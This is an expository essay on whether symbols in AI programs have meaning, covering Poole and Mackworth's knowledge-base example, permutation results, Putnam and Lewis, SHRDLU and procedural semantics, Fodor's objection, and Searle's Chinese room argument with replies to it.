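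Without such an account, nobody can say whether a rule is correct. McDermott described a system called AMORD, in which programmers used the symbol SHOW to mean, roughly, that the system wants to know whether something is true. An insurance company might add a rule to cancel John Doe's policy if anyone wants to know about his health. A clerk then asks which customers are in bad health. The question contains a variable that can stand for any customer, including John Doe, so it matches the rule and the program cancels his policy. SHOW made the machine do something definite, but neither the programmers nor McDermott could say exactly what it meant.

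McDermott did not think this kind of semantics gave the machine any understanding. He answered the objection that people don't carry Tarski's theory in their heads by saying that nobody had proposed putting it in a robot's head either. The theory was a tool for the people who analyse the notation.

Many researchers of the time did not share this view. Four years before his hypothesis about knowledge representation appeared in his thesis, Smith was planning a special newsletter issue on the subject with Ronald Brachman, and they decided to survey the field. In the questionnaire, Smith (1978, *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?*) wrote that he and Brachman were "not convinced" that researchers worked within a generally shared framework. One question listed three things on the machine's side: the data structures, the program that handles them, and the process that results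 when the program runs. On the other side were the world, a person's thinking about it, the language people use to describe it, and "an abstract thing called 'knowledge about the world'". Smith asked which of the three was supposed to represent which of the four, which allows twelve possible pairings, and an answer could combine several of them.

In another question, Smith asked researchers whether they belonged to a camp that studied which statements were true and what followed from them, to one that studied procedures for handling symbols without much concern for their meaning, to both, or to neither. He also offered five opinions about ordinary logic, including that it was adequate and the hard part was deciding what to say in it, and that its assumptions were so wrong that nothing written in it could be suitable. In *Special issue on knowledge representation*, Brachman and Smith said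 they hoped the answers would show clearly how researchers understood their field. According to *The Knowledge Level*, an online summary of a later paper by Allen Newell, the answers showed no consensus even on technical matters such as how to represent "all" and "some", or what it meant to find the value of an expression.

A computer can easily take "3 + 4" and return its value, 7. Smith pointed out that it cannot do the same for "J. S. Bach", because the name refers to a man who is not inside the computer. It can at most return another description of him. Tarski's method can still connect the name to Bach, because a machine does not have to carry out the assignment of objects to names. But a set of sentences always allows other assignments of objects to its names.

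### Kim, a room and the number five

David Poole and Alan Mackworth use a small knowledge base to introduce this topic in *Symbols and Semantics*, part of the third edition of their AI textbook. It contains two facts and a rule:

- kim is in r123.
- r123 is part of cs_building.
- If Z is part of Y and X is in Z, then X is in Y.

The designer uses the symbols kim, r123 and cs_building for a person, a room and a computer science building. The computer substitutes kim for X, r123 for Z and cs_building for Y, and derives that kim is in cs_building.

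In logic, an *interpretation* assigns things and relations to the symbols in a set of sentences, and a *model* is an interpretation under which all the sentences are true. If what the designer told the computer is true, the intended interpretation is a model, but there are others. Suppose kim means 2, r123 means 5, cs_building means 9, and both "is in" and "is part of" mean "is less than". The facts then mean that 2 is less than 5 and 5 is less than 9. The rule means that if Z is less than Y and X is less than Z, then X is less than Y, which is true of all numbers. The computer's conclusion, that 2 is less than 9, is also true. The computer would make the same inference in the same steps whichever interpretation its designer had in mind.

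The designer can rule this interpretation out by adding more sentences. If Lee works next door, for example, the designer can add that lee is in r124, that r124 is part of cs_building, and that nothing is in both r123 and r124. "Less than" then no longer works, whatever numbers we choose. Kim's number has to be less than r123's, and Lee's less than r124's, so the smaller of Kim's and Lee's numbers is less than both rooms' numbers. That means something is "in" both rooms, which contradicts the last sentence the designer added.

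However, we can always build another numerical interpretation from the intended one. Suppose for simplicity that the sentences are about only five things, and number them: Kim is 1, Lee is 2, r123 is 3, r124 is 4 and the building is 5. Let "is in" hold only between 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 2 and 5. Let "is part of" hold only between 3 and 5 and between 4 and 5. All the sentences are true again. The one about the two rooms is true because no number is "in" both 3 and 4. English has no words for these relations, but in logic any list of pairs is a relation.

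This always works. Take any model and match its things one-to-one with any other things, leaving nothing out on either side. If *p* is the matching, *p*(*a*) is the partner of *a*. Each name that referred to *a* now refers to *p*(*a*), and each relation *R* gives way to a new relation *R*′, where

*R*′(*p*(*a*), *p*(*b*)) holds exactly when *R*(*a*, *b*) held.

A simple sentence such as "kim is in r123" is then true in the new interpretation exactly when it was true in the old one. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "if" depend only on whether their parts are true, so they don't change either. A sentence about everything keeps its truth value because everything on each side has a partner on the other. So does "X is the same thing as Y", because two different things never share a partner.

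The partners can also be the original things rearranged, which is why logicians call this a permutation result. We could let "kim" refer to the room and "r123" refer to Kim, and reinterpret "is in" so that it holds between the room and Kim. The sentence "kim is in r123" would still be true.

So adding axioms can never single out the intended subject. The designer could add Kim's job, birthday and shoe size, but each new sentence that is true of the office is also true of the five numbers (or of a longer list, if the sentence mentions new things), once we carry its relations across. More sentences can exclude models with a different structure, as the sentence about Lee excluded "less than", but they cannot distinguish between models with the same structure.

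### Putnam's cats and cherries

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied results of this kind to human language in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam made the reinterpretation preserve the truth of sentences in every possible situation as well as in the actual one. His example was "A cat is on a mat". Putnam distinguished three kinds of situation:

- A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. Here "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
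- A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree. Here the words have their usual reference.
- No cat is on a mat. Here "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, the tiny particles inside protons.

The sentence is true in the first two kinds of situation and false in the third, since no cherry is on a quark. It is therefore true in the same situations as on the usual reading. But because some cats are in fact on mats and some cherries are on trees, "cat" refers to cherries on the new reading. Putnam showed that the same can be done for a whole language, so knowing when every sentence would be true is not enough to work out what the individual words refer to.

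Putnam used such results against metaphysical realism, his name for the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test people could ever devise, might be false. He replied that if the theory is consistent, some interpretation makes it true of the world, as long as the world contains enough things. A realist who still calls the theory false has to explain why that interpretation is wrong. The obvious answer is that causes connect words to things, so "cat" refers to cats because people have seen and stroked cats, not cherries. Putnam said this was just more theory, because the sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to use it in the right way" contains words such as "causes", which we can reinterpret too.

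David Lewis answered in 1984 that this misunderstands the causal proposal, which says an interpretation is right only if causes really connect words to things, not merely if a sentence about causes comes out true. Lewis preferred a different constraint. He argued that some properties, such as being a cat, mark real similarities between things, and that they are better candidates for what a word means than a property put together from unrelated cases.

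Lewis's reply to the "just more theory" objection seems right to us. If a sensor adds "kim is in r123" to the knowledge base because Kim entered the room, that connection is a physical fact about the building, and reinterpreting the word "sensor" would not remove it. This still leaves open which causal connection matters, since electricity and the sensor's manufacturer also help cause the sentence to appear. But the permutation result shows only that sentences can't determine by themselves what their names refer to, so something else still could.

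### Meaning in the user's head

In *Symbols and Semantics*, Poole and Mackworth conclude that the symbols have their meanings only in the user's head. The computer turns some symbols into others, and the person who supplied the sentences interprets the answers. This is the borrowed-meaning claim, and the paper also explains how a computer can still be useful if it is true. A conclusion follows logically from a set of sentences only if it is true in every model of them. So if the designer's sentences are true of the office, the computer's conclusion must be too. The computer doesn't need any information about which subject is intended, because its conclusion holds for every subject that makes the sentences true.

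The same explanation covers what a computer doesn't know, such as whether Kim is asleep. The knowledge base doesn't settle this, so "kim is asleep" is true in some of its models and false in others. In *The Computer's View of Semantics*, from the first edition of their book, Poole and Mackworth write that, as far as the computer is concerned, any of these models could be the intended interpretation. They restrict their conclusion to computers that can't perceive or act, so they don't claim that a computer with a camera or an arm would still get all its meaning from people.

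The permutation result would also apply to a user whose knowledge of the office consisted only of sentences, and "r123" in that user's thoughts could refer to the number 3. Presumably it refers to the room because the user has been there, or has heard about it from someone who has. If so, people's symbols have meaning because of something besides sentences, and we would need a further argument to show that a machine could never have it.

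Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, argues from the nature of symbols that their meanings cannot explain the meanings of thoughts. On Horst's analysis, to say that a written word means something is to say something about conventions or about what people intend by it. Explaining the meanings of Kim's thoughts by the meanings of symbols in Kim's brain is therefore circular, because conventions and intentions already involve thoughts. Horst also considers a weaker sense of meaning, in which a symbol only has to be *interpretable* as being about something. The permutation result suggests that this sense is too weak to help, since the knowledge base about Kim can also be interpreted as being about numbers.

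A defender of computational theories of mind can reply that symbols in the brain don't have meaning by convention, and might instead get it from how they are connected to things or from what they do. Horst's argument doesn't refute this, but it shows that the defender must then explain the connection, and that calling a brain state a "symbol" doesn't explain it. In a preface added in 2011, Horst stood by these criticisms but wished he had said more about how other notions of representation might be useful in studying the mind.

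### Representations as stand-ins

In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) call a representation a *surrogate* because a reasoner operates on it in place of the thing itself. Reasoning happens inside a program or a person, but most of the things it is about are outside. A program that plans how to assemble a bicycle has no wheels or chains in its memory, so it works on stand-ins for them. Davis and colleagues say that the semantics of a representation is the correspondence between the surrogate and the thing it stands for.

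A surrogate always leaves something out. Woods described a program from 1963 that stored families only as parents and their children, and worked out other relationships from these. When someone entered the fact that Harry was John's uncle, the program couldn't determine whether to store Harry as a brother of John's father or of John's mother. Davis and colleagues conclude more generally that anyone who reasons widely enough about the natural world will make mistakes, even if every inference is logically sound, because their representation of it is imperfect.

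They also distinguish a semantic network from a graph, the data structure programmers use to store it. A graph can contain any pattern of links, including a loop, but a network about families can't have a loop in its parent links, because nobody is their own ancestor. The subject therefore restricts the form of the network, and the restriction remains even if we replace all the names with gensyms.

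This restriction narrows down the subject but doesn't identify it. Prerequisites for university courses cannot form loops either, nor can the parts of an engine. A programmer also has to add a check for loops or take care not to enter any. Davis and colleagues write that someone must specify the correspondence between a surrogate and the world, but they don't discuss whether that correspondence could exist without a designer. Their view is compatible with the borrowed-meaning claim, but it adds that people build representations to get things done, an important point that Poole and Mackworth's example leaves out.

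Suppose the university connects Kim's knowledge base to the building. A reader at each door adds a sentence when someone uses a badge, and the program switches on the ventilation in any occupied room. If we replace every name in the program with a gensym, the right fans still come on. To explain why the air in r123 stays fresh while Kim is working there, we have to mention people and rooms, and the interpretation in terms of numbers doesn't help. McDermott's test therefore shows that the program's success depended on how its symbols were linked to each other and to the doors and fans, and that the name "kim" contributed nothing. This is consistent with McDermott's advice about G0034, since he asked programmers to see whether they could still make a case for their programs without the names.

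These connections don't settle what the renamed symbol refers to. If Kim lends the badge to Lee, the program will store the same sentence as before. That sentence might be a false one about Kim, or a true one about whoever is carrying the badge. The program would switch on the same fan in either case.

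## SHRDLU and the view that meaning is what a symbol makes the machine do

Kim's knowledge base keeps its sentences separate from the routine that draws conclusions from them. Terry Winograd largely gave up this separation in SHRDLU, a program he wrote at MIT and finished in 1971, which holds a typed conversation in English about toy blocks. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, he explains that he wrote much of its knowledge as small procedures. Even the dictionary entry for "cube" is a call to a program, so SHRDLU is a good case for testing the remark that data structures are only instructions.

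SHRDLU simulates a robot hand, a table, a box, and some blocks and pyramids, and draws them on a television screen. The user types a command, a question or a fact, and the program replies after 10 or 15 seconds. Winograd kept the subject this small so that the program could combine grammar, word meanings and reasoning about the blocks.

Some earlier programs had seemed to understand English without doing any of this. ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist, looked for phrases such as "I am" and turned the rest of the sentence into a question. Winograd (1974) pointed out in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that if someone types "I am therefore I think", ELIZA asks how long they have been therefore they think. He warned that people often read their own ideas into a program's behaviour. But he also thought we can judge understanding by what a listener does. If someone asks you to do something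 and you do it, or at least try, they can say you understood the request.

### From a sentence to a moving hand

Part of SHRDLU's memory is a list of simple facts. (IS B1 BLOCK) records that B1 is a block, (COLOR-OF B1 RED) that it is red, and (SUPPORT B1 B2) that B2 rests on it. In a footnote, Winograd says he replaced some of the program's symbols with more readable ones for publication. SHRDLU had run with the less readable symbols, so it had already passed a mild form of McDermott's renaming test.

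Suppose the user types "pick up a big red block", and the only big red block, B1, has a green block on it. A parser, which works out grammatical structure, identifies the sentence as a command and "a big red block" as a noun group. The definitions of the words then run as programs. The one for "pick up" checks whether the user means one object or several, because "pick up a block" means grasping it and raising the hand, while "pick up all of your toys" means putting them in the box.

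The noun group becomes a search procedure in PLANNER, a language for stating goals. The procedure includes the lines (GOAL (IS ?X BLOCK)) and (GOAL (COLOR-OF ?X RED)), as well as a test for size. The symbol ?X is a blank. PLANNER fills it with an object that memory lists as a block and goes on to the next line. If that object fails a test, PLANNER backs up and tries another, until it reaches B1, which passes every test.

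The hand can't lift B1 until the green block is off it. The concept of clearing something off is a procedure called CLEARTOP, which checks whether the object supports anything. If it does, CLEARTOP calls GET-RID-OF and then checks again. If it doesn't, CLEARTOP records that the top is clear. GET-RID-OF calls PUTON, which looks for an empty place on the table and calls PUT. PUT works out where the hand has to go and calls MOVEHAND. Once the green block is on the table, the hand grasps B1 and rises, and the program prints OK.

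SHRDLU also records which goal led to which. In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user asks why it picked up a green pyramid, and SHRDLU answers that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. The user asks "why" four more times, and each answer comes from one step further up the record: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

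### Statements or procedures

AI researchers of the 1970s disagreed about whether programs should store knowledge as statements, which they called "declarative", or as procedures. Rapaport's (2001) reading list, *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy*, begins with a paper by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true.

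SHRDLU shows a weakness of storing knowledge as procedures. When the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program answers that it doesn't know, because it finds no example in the scene. The user then tells it to stack up two pyramids. It tries, fails and prints "I can't". Winograd comments that the system cannot examine the details of its own programs, although these determine what it can do. A stored statement that nothing can rest on a pyramid would have let it answer the question at once.

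A statement can also serve several purposes. The user tells SHRDLU that they own the blocks that are not red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU turns this into procedures, and when the user asks whether they own the box, it answers no, because the box supports a pyramid. The first half of the user's sentence also implies that any block the user does not own is red. But a procedure that establishes ownership by finding a block and checking its colour can't run backwards to reach that conclusion, so a programmer would have to write another one.

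But a list of statements doesn't determine which of them to use or when. CLEARTOP gives its steps in order, while a general method for drawing logical conclusions has to search for them. Winograd thought some of these methods would need astronomical amounts of processing in complex situations.

He soon looked for a middle way. His 1974 Tokyo lectures compare the existing methods and sketch one that combines their features. He developed the idea in a 1975 paper, *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy*. A frame is a description of a kind of thing, with places for its usual properties, and a programmer can attach procedures to it. For example, a frame for dates might state that a date has a day, a month and a year, and include a procedure that works out the day of the week. The program can still use the statements for many purposes, and the procedure does the one job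 that would be awkward to state as a fact.

Both sides were discussing how to build programs, and either could have accepted that people supply all the meaning. Whether SUPPORT appears in a statement or a procedure, we can still ask what connects it to one object resting on another.

### Procedural semantics

Some researchers answered that the procedures themselves are the meaning. Winograd saw speaking to people as a way of setting off procedures inside them. *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics* (Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat, 1995) credits William Woods with introducing the idea to computational linguistics in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when he proposed representing the meaning of a sentence as a procedure that a computer can run.

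Woods's own LUNAR system worked this way. It answered geologists' questions about the rocks astronauts had brought back from the moon. According to Winograd's lectures, it translated each English question into a request in a query language, then ran the request on NASA's data. For example, it might answer 5 to the question "How many breccias contain olivine?" (Breccias are rocks made of broken fragments, and olivine is a mineral.) In the simplest case, the procedure for such a question tests each sample and counts those that pass.

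The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to people in a 1977 paper called *Procedural Semantics*. On this view, a listener compiles a sentence into a mental program and then decides whether to run it. To know what a sentence means is to have a procedure for verifying it if it is a statement, answering it if it is a question, or carrying it out if it is a command. Because compiling and running are separate steps, a person can understand the command "jump out of the window" without obeying it.

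Procedural semantics turns the operational-meaning claim into a theory of language, in which to understand a meaning is to have the right instructions, for people as well as machines. People who say that data structures are *only* instructions usually mean that they have no meaning. Proponents of procedural semantics agree that data structures are instructions, but don't conclude that they are meaningless.

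SHRDLU provides some evidence for this view. The user tells it that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then asks whether there are any steeples. It finds none. When told to build one, it clears a green cube and stacks the pieces. The same definition lets the program both recognise a steeple and make one, which is much of what we would expect from a child who had learned the word.

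One difficulty is that many procedures can go with the same meaning. To find a red cube that supports a pyramid, SHRDLU looks for a red cube and then checks what is on it. It could instead start with the pyramids and look underneath, and the phrase would mean the same thing. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Procedural Semantics*, treats properties as abstractions from procedures, so that two procedures can test for the same property. This resembles Reynolds's result that two ways of storing a stack can be equivalent. But we then have to say when two procedures test for the same property. If we say they do when both give the right result for every object, we are using the property to sort the procedures instead of explaining it in terms of them.

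Another difficulty is that people understand many statements they cannot check, such as that it was raining exactly a thousand years ago where the MIT laboratory now stands. Woods extended the idea to abstract procedures that people may be unable to carry out, and defended it as a general account in *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning* (Woods, 1981). This solves the problem but makes the theory less distinctive, because an ideal procedure that nobody can run is close to a statement of what would make the sentence true, which Tarski's method supplies.

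Procedures also need an interpretation. Fernandes and colleagues note that nobody had precisely defined the semantics of Woods's notation, and that published accounts relied heavily on how it worked in LISP. They supplied a formal definition, which an engineer can see as tidying up. But the need for one is a warning to anyone who hoped that procedures would explain meaning, because the procedures turned out to be another language whose meaning somebody had to state.

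### Fodor's objection

In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), Jerry Fodor used this problem to attack the whole approach. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes Fodor's target as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor wanted a theory of meaning to explain how language connects with the world, and he argued that compiling a sentence into a program can't explain this.

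If a hearer translates "a block supports a pyramid" into PLANNER, the result contains the symbol SUPPORT, and we can ask what that symbol means just as we could ask about the English word. Similarly, someone who reads neither Finnish nor Hungarian will not learn what a Finnish sentence means from a Hungarian translation.

A defender of procedural semantics can reply that the translation continues past PLANNER down to machine code, which the circuits carry out without further translation. Machine code also has a clear interpretation, but Fodor pointed out that on this interpretation it is about the machine's own states, a point that Sloman used in favour of machine understanding. The question whether a block supports a pyramid becomes a series of orders, like those in the dog program, that refer to cells and numbers but not to blocks.

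If compiling preserves meaning, the English question was about memory cells all along, which is false. If it doesn't, we can't learn what the English question means from the machine code. Either way, the defender needs something other than compiling to explain how "block" comes to be about blocks.

Fodor supported this with a comparison he credited to the philosopher Georges Rey, which Rapaport (2015) quotes in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*. One computer simulates the 1967 Six Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and another simulates, or perhaps actually plays, a game of chess. Fodor says that the two programs could be such that what happens inside one machine is "identical, step by step" to what happens inside the other.

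For example, the number 12 in cell 300 might stand for a knight on a certain square in the chess program and for a brigade on a certain road in the war simulation. Both programs compare and change the same numbers in the same order, so the brigade advances whenever the knight moves. A chess program would normally draw a board and a war simulation a map, but a programmer could leave the drawing to a separate device and have both programs send it the same list of numbers. If the meaning of a symbol were its part in the machine's internal procedures, the two programs would have to mean the same thing.

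Nobody seems to have written this pair of programs, and a realistic war would be hard to fit to the rules of chess. Rapaport mentions an example that comes fairly close, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. He also discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, in which a program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given the numerals 115 and 20 in base 10, it prints 5. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the same steps would give a wrong answer to people who count in base 13.

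Fodor's comparison extends the permutation result from sentences by themselves to sentences that a machine acts on, as long as the machine only reads and writes its own memory.

### Symbols about symbols

Smith, writing about programming languages, says that the data structures in a finance program stand for people and money, but the terms of the program stand for the data structures. In SHRDLU, a line of CLEARTOP is about records such as (SUPPORT B1 B2), and the records are about blocks. Running the program shows how the line relates to the records, because the circuits find and change them, but it doesn't show how the records relate to the blocks. Smith suspected that programmers confused what a term makes the machine do with what the term refers to because the terms in their programs are always about other symbols.

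SHRDLU makes this confusion especially easy, because its blocks are also in memory. A simulated block's location consists of numbers that the machine stores and uses to draw the picture. Barring a programming error, SHRDLU can't be wrong about where a block is. When the user says that there were five blocks to the left of the box earlier, SHRDLU replies that there were only four. Winograd explains that the program has complete information about basic properties such as location. Nobody has such complete information about a real table. Procedural semantics works so well for SHRDLU partly because looking at its world and looking in its memory are the same operation.

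LUNAR differs because its rocks were real. Counting records answered the geologist's question only because people had examined the rocks and entered what they found. If a clerk had recorded one rock's results under another, LUNAR would have run the same procedure and might have given the wrong number.

### Johnson-Laird and Wilks

Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor later in 1978, in *What's Wrong With Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics*. He defended the approach as a way to build psychological theories of how people understand language, and denied that it reduced meaning to verification. This is a fair defence of the research, since a psychologist can study how a listener works out which pyramid "it" refers to without first explaining how the listener's thoughts can be about pyramids. But it does not answer Fodor's main point, because a theory of what happens inside the listener does not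 by itself explain how language connects with the world.

Fodor did not withdraw the objection in his three-page answer, *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). It cites *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), in which Jerrold Katz and Fodor himself explained word meanings using "markers" that sort words into broad categories. SHRDLU uses markers too. It answers that a table can't pick up blocks because picking up needs an ANIMATE subject and "table" has the marker INANIMATE. Smith mentions that David Lewis refused to call translation into such markers semantics, for much the same reason that Fodor later gave against compiling. So Fodor's earlier theory was open to his own objection, though this doesn't weaken the objection.

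Johnson-Laird's later work moved towards what Fodor had asked for. *Mental models and meaning* (Fowler, 2015) traces a wider shift in cognitive science since the 1980s, from explaining content by syntax to explaining it by correspondence with the world. Johnson-Laird came to hold that mental models are what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called icons, roughly representations whose parts are arranged like the parts of what they represent. Fowler thinks this change overcame the old objections but is inconsistent, both internally and with other parts of Johnson-Laird's theory. Similar structure alone would also not determine whether the numbers represent the chess game or the war, since the same pattern fits both.

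In *Some thoughts on procedural semantics* (1982), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks called the debate "chronic" and compared the procedural view with three others: that meaning is the conditions under which a sentence is true, that it is how people use the words, and that it depends on acts such as promising or ordering. The comparison helps explain why the two sides failed to engage with each other's arguments. A procedure for carrying out a command fits the idea that speaking is a kind of action, but Fodor was asking something closer to what makes a sentence true.

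Wilks returned to Fodor in a later essay, *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*. Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore had attacked a theory that explains words by their connections with other words. Wilks answered that linking a word to a single thing, or to the same word in capitals, explains nothing. He agreed with Wittgenstein that pointing at something teaches a word only to someone who already has a rough idea of the word's role. He thought meaning depends on how whole structures of representations relate to each other and to the world as a whole. Winograd had similarly said that the meaning of each concept in SHRDLU depends on its connections with all the others.

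Wilks is right that a single link is not enough. If a teacher points at a red cube and says "cube", a beginner might think the word means the colour, the shape or the act of pointing. But Wilks's view also requires a relation between the whole structure and the world, and the chess and war programs show that a structure can lack that relation however rich it is.

### Cameras and arms

Fodor's objection is strong against procedures that stay inside memory, but it does not show that procedures contribute nothing to meaning. In Woods's telephone example, only a program's procedures determined whether the link to BLACK was a statement or part of a definition. Fodor's argument shows that something other than the procedures must connect such differences with actual telephones.

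Now suppose engineers connect the chess computer to a board with a sensor under each square, and the war computer to radio reports from the field. By an enormous coincidence, the two machines might still go through the same steps. But if someone moves the knight, only the chess machine changes. The machine code may still be about memory cells, but the position on the board now helps determine their contents. So even if the machines match internally, their symbols may still be about different things. Supporters of the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room also appeal to such connections.

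Procedural semantics can take advantage of this, because a procedure need not be confined to memory. A procedure for verifying "the block is red" can start by turning a camera towards the block. But the connection with the block then contributes something to the meaning that compiling could not. The account of meaning must therefore include what makes the machine produce a symbol, as well as what the symbol makes the machine do.

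A real block also makes a new kind of error possible. Rapaport once saw a demonstration in which a robot picked up a block and then dropped it, because the block was not in quite the right place. The program went on executing "perfectly", but the people watching could see a failure because they compared the instructions with the block on the floor. The robot could have detected it too, with a camera and a procedure for checking its grip. We can say that a record such as "the hand is holding B1" was false of the real block, which would make no sense if the record were only about a memory cell. But a camera or an arm doesn't explain why the record is about that block, or why it counts as false instead of being about something else. Fodor later worked on this problem in his causal theory of content.

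In the 1978 paper, Fodor also doubted that sensors would rescue procedural semantics. He thought that defining ordinary words by what sensors detect would revive the old empiricist project of building every idea out of sensations, which philosophers had tried without success. SHRDLU's vocabulary suits this project unusually well, because a camera can measure the sides of a cube and an arm can test whether one block supports another. But Winograd thought that people could not define even "chair" exactly, and that words such as "democracy" were harder still.

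Fodor's doubt applies to theories that require each word to be defined by sensor readings. It doesn't rule out connections that run through many other words or through other people. When the user types that the blue pyramid is theirs, SHRDLU accepts it without checking. Even a robot with excellent cameras couldn't tell who owns the pyramid by looking at it, and would have to ask somebody.

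## The Chinese room

SHRDLU's world was small enough to keep in memory, but in the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories from everyday life. These programs relied on *scripts*, stored outlines of typical events. A restaurant script, for example, lists the usual steps of a visit: a customer comes in, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives two stories of this kind. In one, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other, a man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story mentions eating, but people answer that the second man ate his hamburger and the first didn't. Schank's programs could give such answers too, because they used stored information to fill in what the stories left out.

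In 1978 Schank wrote that his program SAM understood stories. According to David Cole's *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank meant that SAM could build a chain of causes representing what took place. Searle attacked a bolder claim, which he called *strong AI*. It holds that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. In a note, he says he does not attribute this view to Schank. Searle had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of programs as tools for studying the mind.

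### The man with the rule book

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. Then they pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules in English "the program".

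Suppose the rules are so good, and Searle so practised, that his answers match a native speaker's. He would pass the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. Yet he doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger", or even that the stories are about food. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those because he understands them. With the Chinese stories, he does everything a computer would do. Searle concludes that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't be enough to make a computer understand it either.

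In 2001 the researcher Robert Damper dismissed the example because a program that could pass Turing's test seemed like science fiction. That objection is no longer persuasive now that language models converse fluently in Chinese. A person could in principle work through a language model's multiplications by hand, although at one per second a model with 100 billion weights would take over 3,000 years to produce each word. Dennett thinks such slowness matters, because a system that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice. But Searle's claim is about understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages.

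### The premise about form and content

Searle later restated the argument in numbered premises:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor is enough to produce it.

Searle concludes that programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are enough to produce them. The first premise applies the formality claim to programs, and few people in this debate deny the second, so the conclusion depends mainly on the third.

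Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, calls the third premise a logical truth. To support it, he imagines that he reads the Chinese symbols in the room as moves in a chess game, while someone looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. The shapes and rules fit both of these readings and the Chinese one. The example is close to Fodor's comparison of the chess program with the war simulation, and to the permutation result about Kim's office. The third premise is therefore well supported if "form" means the symbols and rules considered apart from everything else.

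A working computer, however, is more than symbols and rules. Dennett notes that a program lying on a shelf can't add two numbers. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a similar objection. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. In their view, we know too little about meaning to rule out that it consists of syntax. Searle replied that physicists could explain light by the causal powers of electromagnetic radiation, but symbols considered purely as symbols have no physical powers. Hardware does have physical powers, he noted, such as producing heat and noise,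 but strong AI holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

This reply leaves out a middle position. A program also specifies a pattern of causes and effects, and any hardware that runs it must really have that pattern. Similarly, the recipe determines which physical process the cook carries out, even though it doesn't itself make the cake crumbly. Searle and his critics disagree about whether a pattern of causes could be enough for understanding, and the third premise doesn't settle that question.

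### The system and the man

Many critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. On this *systems reply*, the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. Smith similarly complained that Searle confused an inner process with the system around it.

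Searle responds by letting the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concludes that the system doesn't know it either, because everything in the system is in the man.

This assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, rejected the assumption in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone agrees Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but that Dr. Jekyll might, if the process met certain other conditions. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he added that a man who had memorised the rules would be doing what computers do when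 they run an interpreter. A PC running a program that imitates an old games console, for example, can have plenty of memory left when the imitated console runs out.

Cole gives another reason to separate the two. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will depend on the program and its data, not on Searle's own height or breakfast. So if running the program does create an understanding of Chinese, the one who understands isn't Searle.

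Searle objected that the only reason to credit the inner system with understanding is that its answers match a Chinese speaker's, and that the two sides disagree about whether this reason is good enough. He added that we could also describe a stomach as taking in information, processing it and giving out results. The systems reply shows that we can't infer the system's ignorance from the man's, so Searle's proof fails. But his opponents still need a positive reason to think that the system understands anything.

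### Robots and simulated brains

Supporters of the *robot reply* try to give such a reason by putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbol for hamburgers has some connection with hamburgers. Searle points out that they have conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know either fact, so to him they are just more symbols to match.

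In his 1980 response to Searle, Fodor agreed that running a program isn't enough for having beliefs, but thought that the right causal connections with the world could supply what was missing. On his view, a connection that runs through a man in the robot's head might be the wrong kind. He couldn't say what the right kind was, so his position was incomplete. Searle's answer is incomplete too, because it again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, the whole system doesn't either. Accepting the robot reply means giving up strong AI as Searle defined it, since a program that needs a body isn't enough by itself. Whether a machine with a body could understand remains open.

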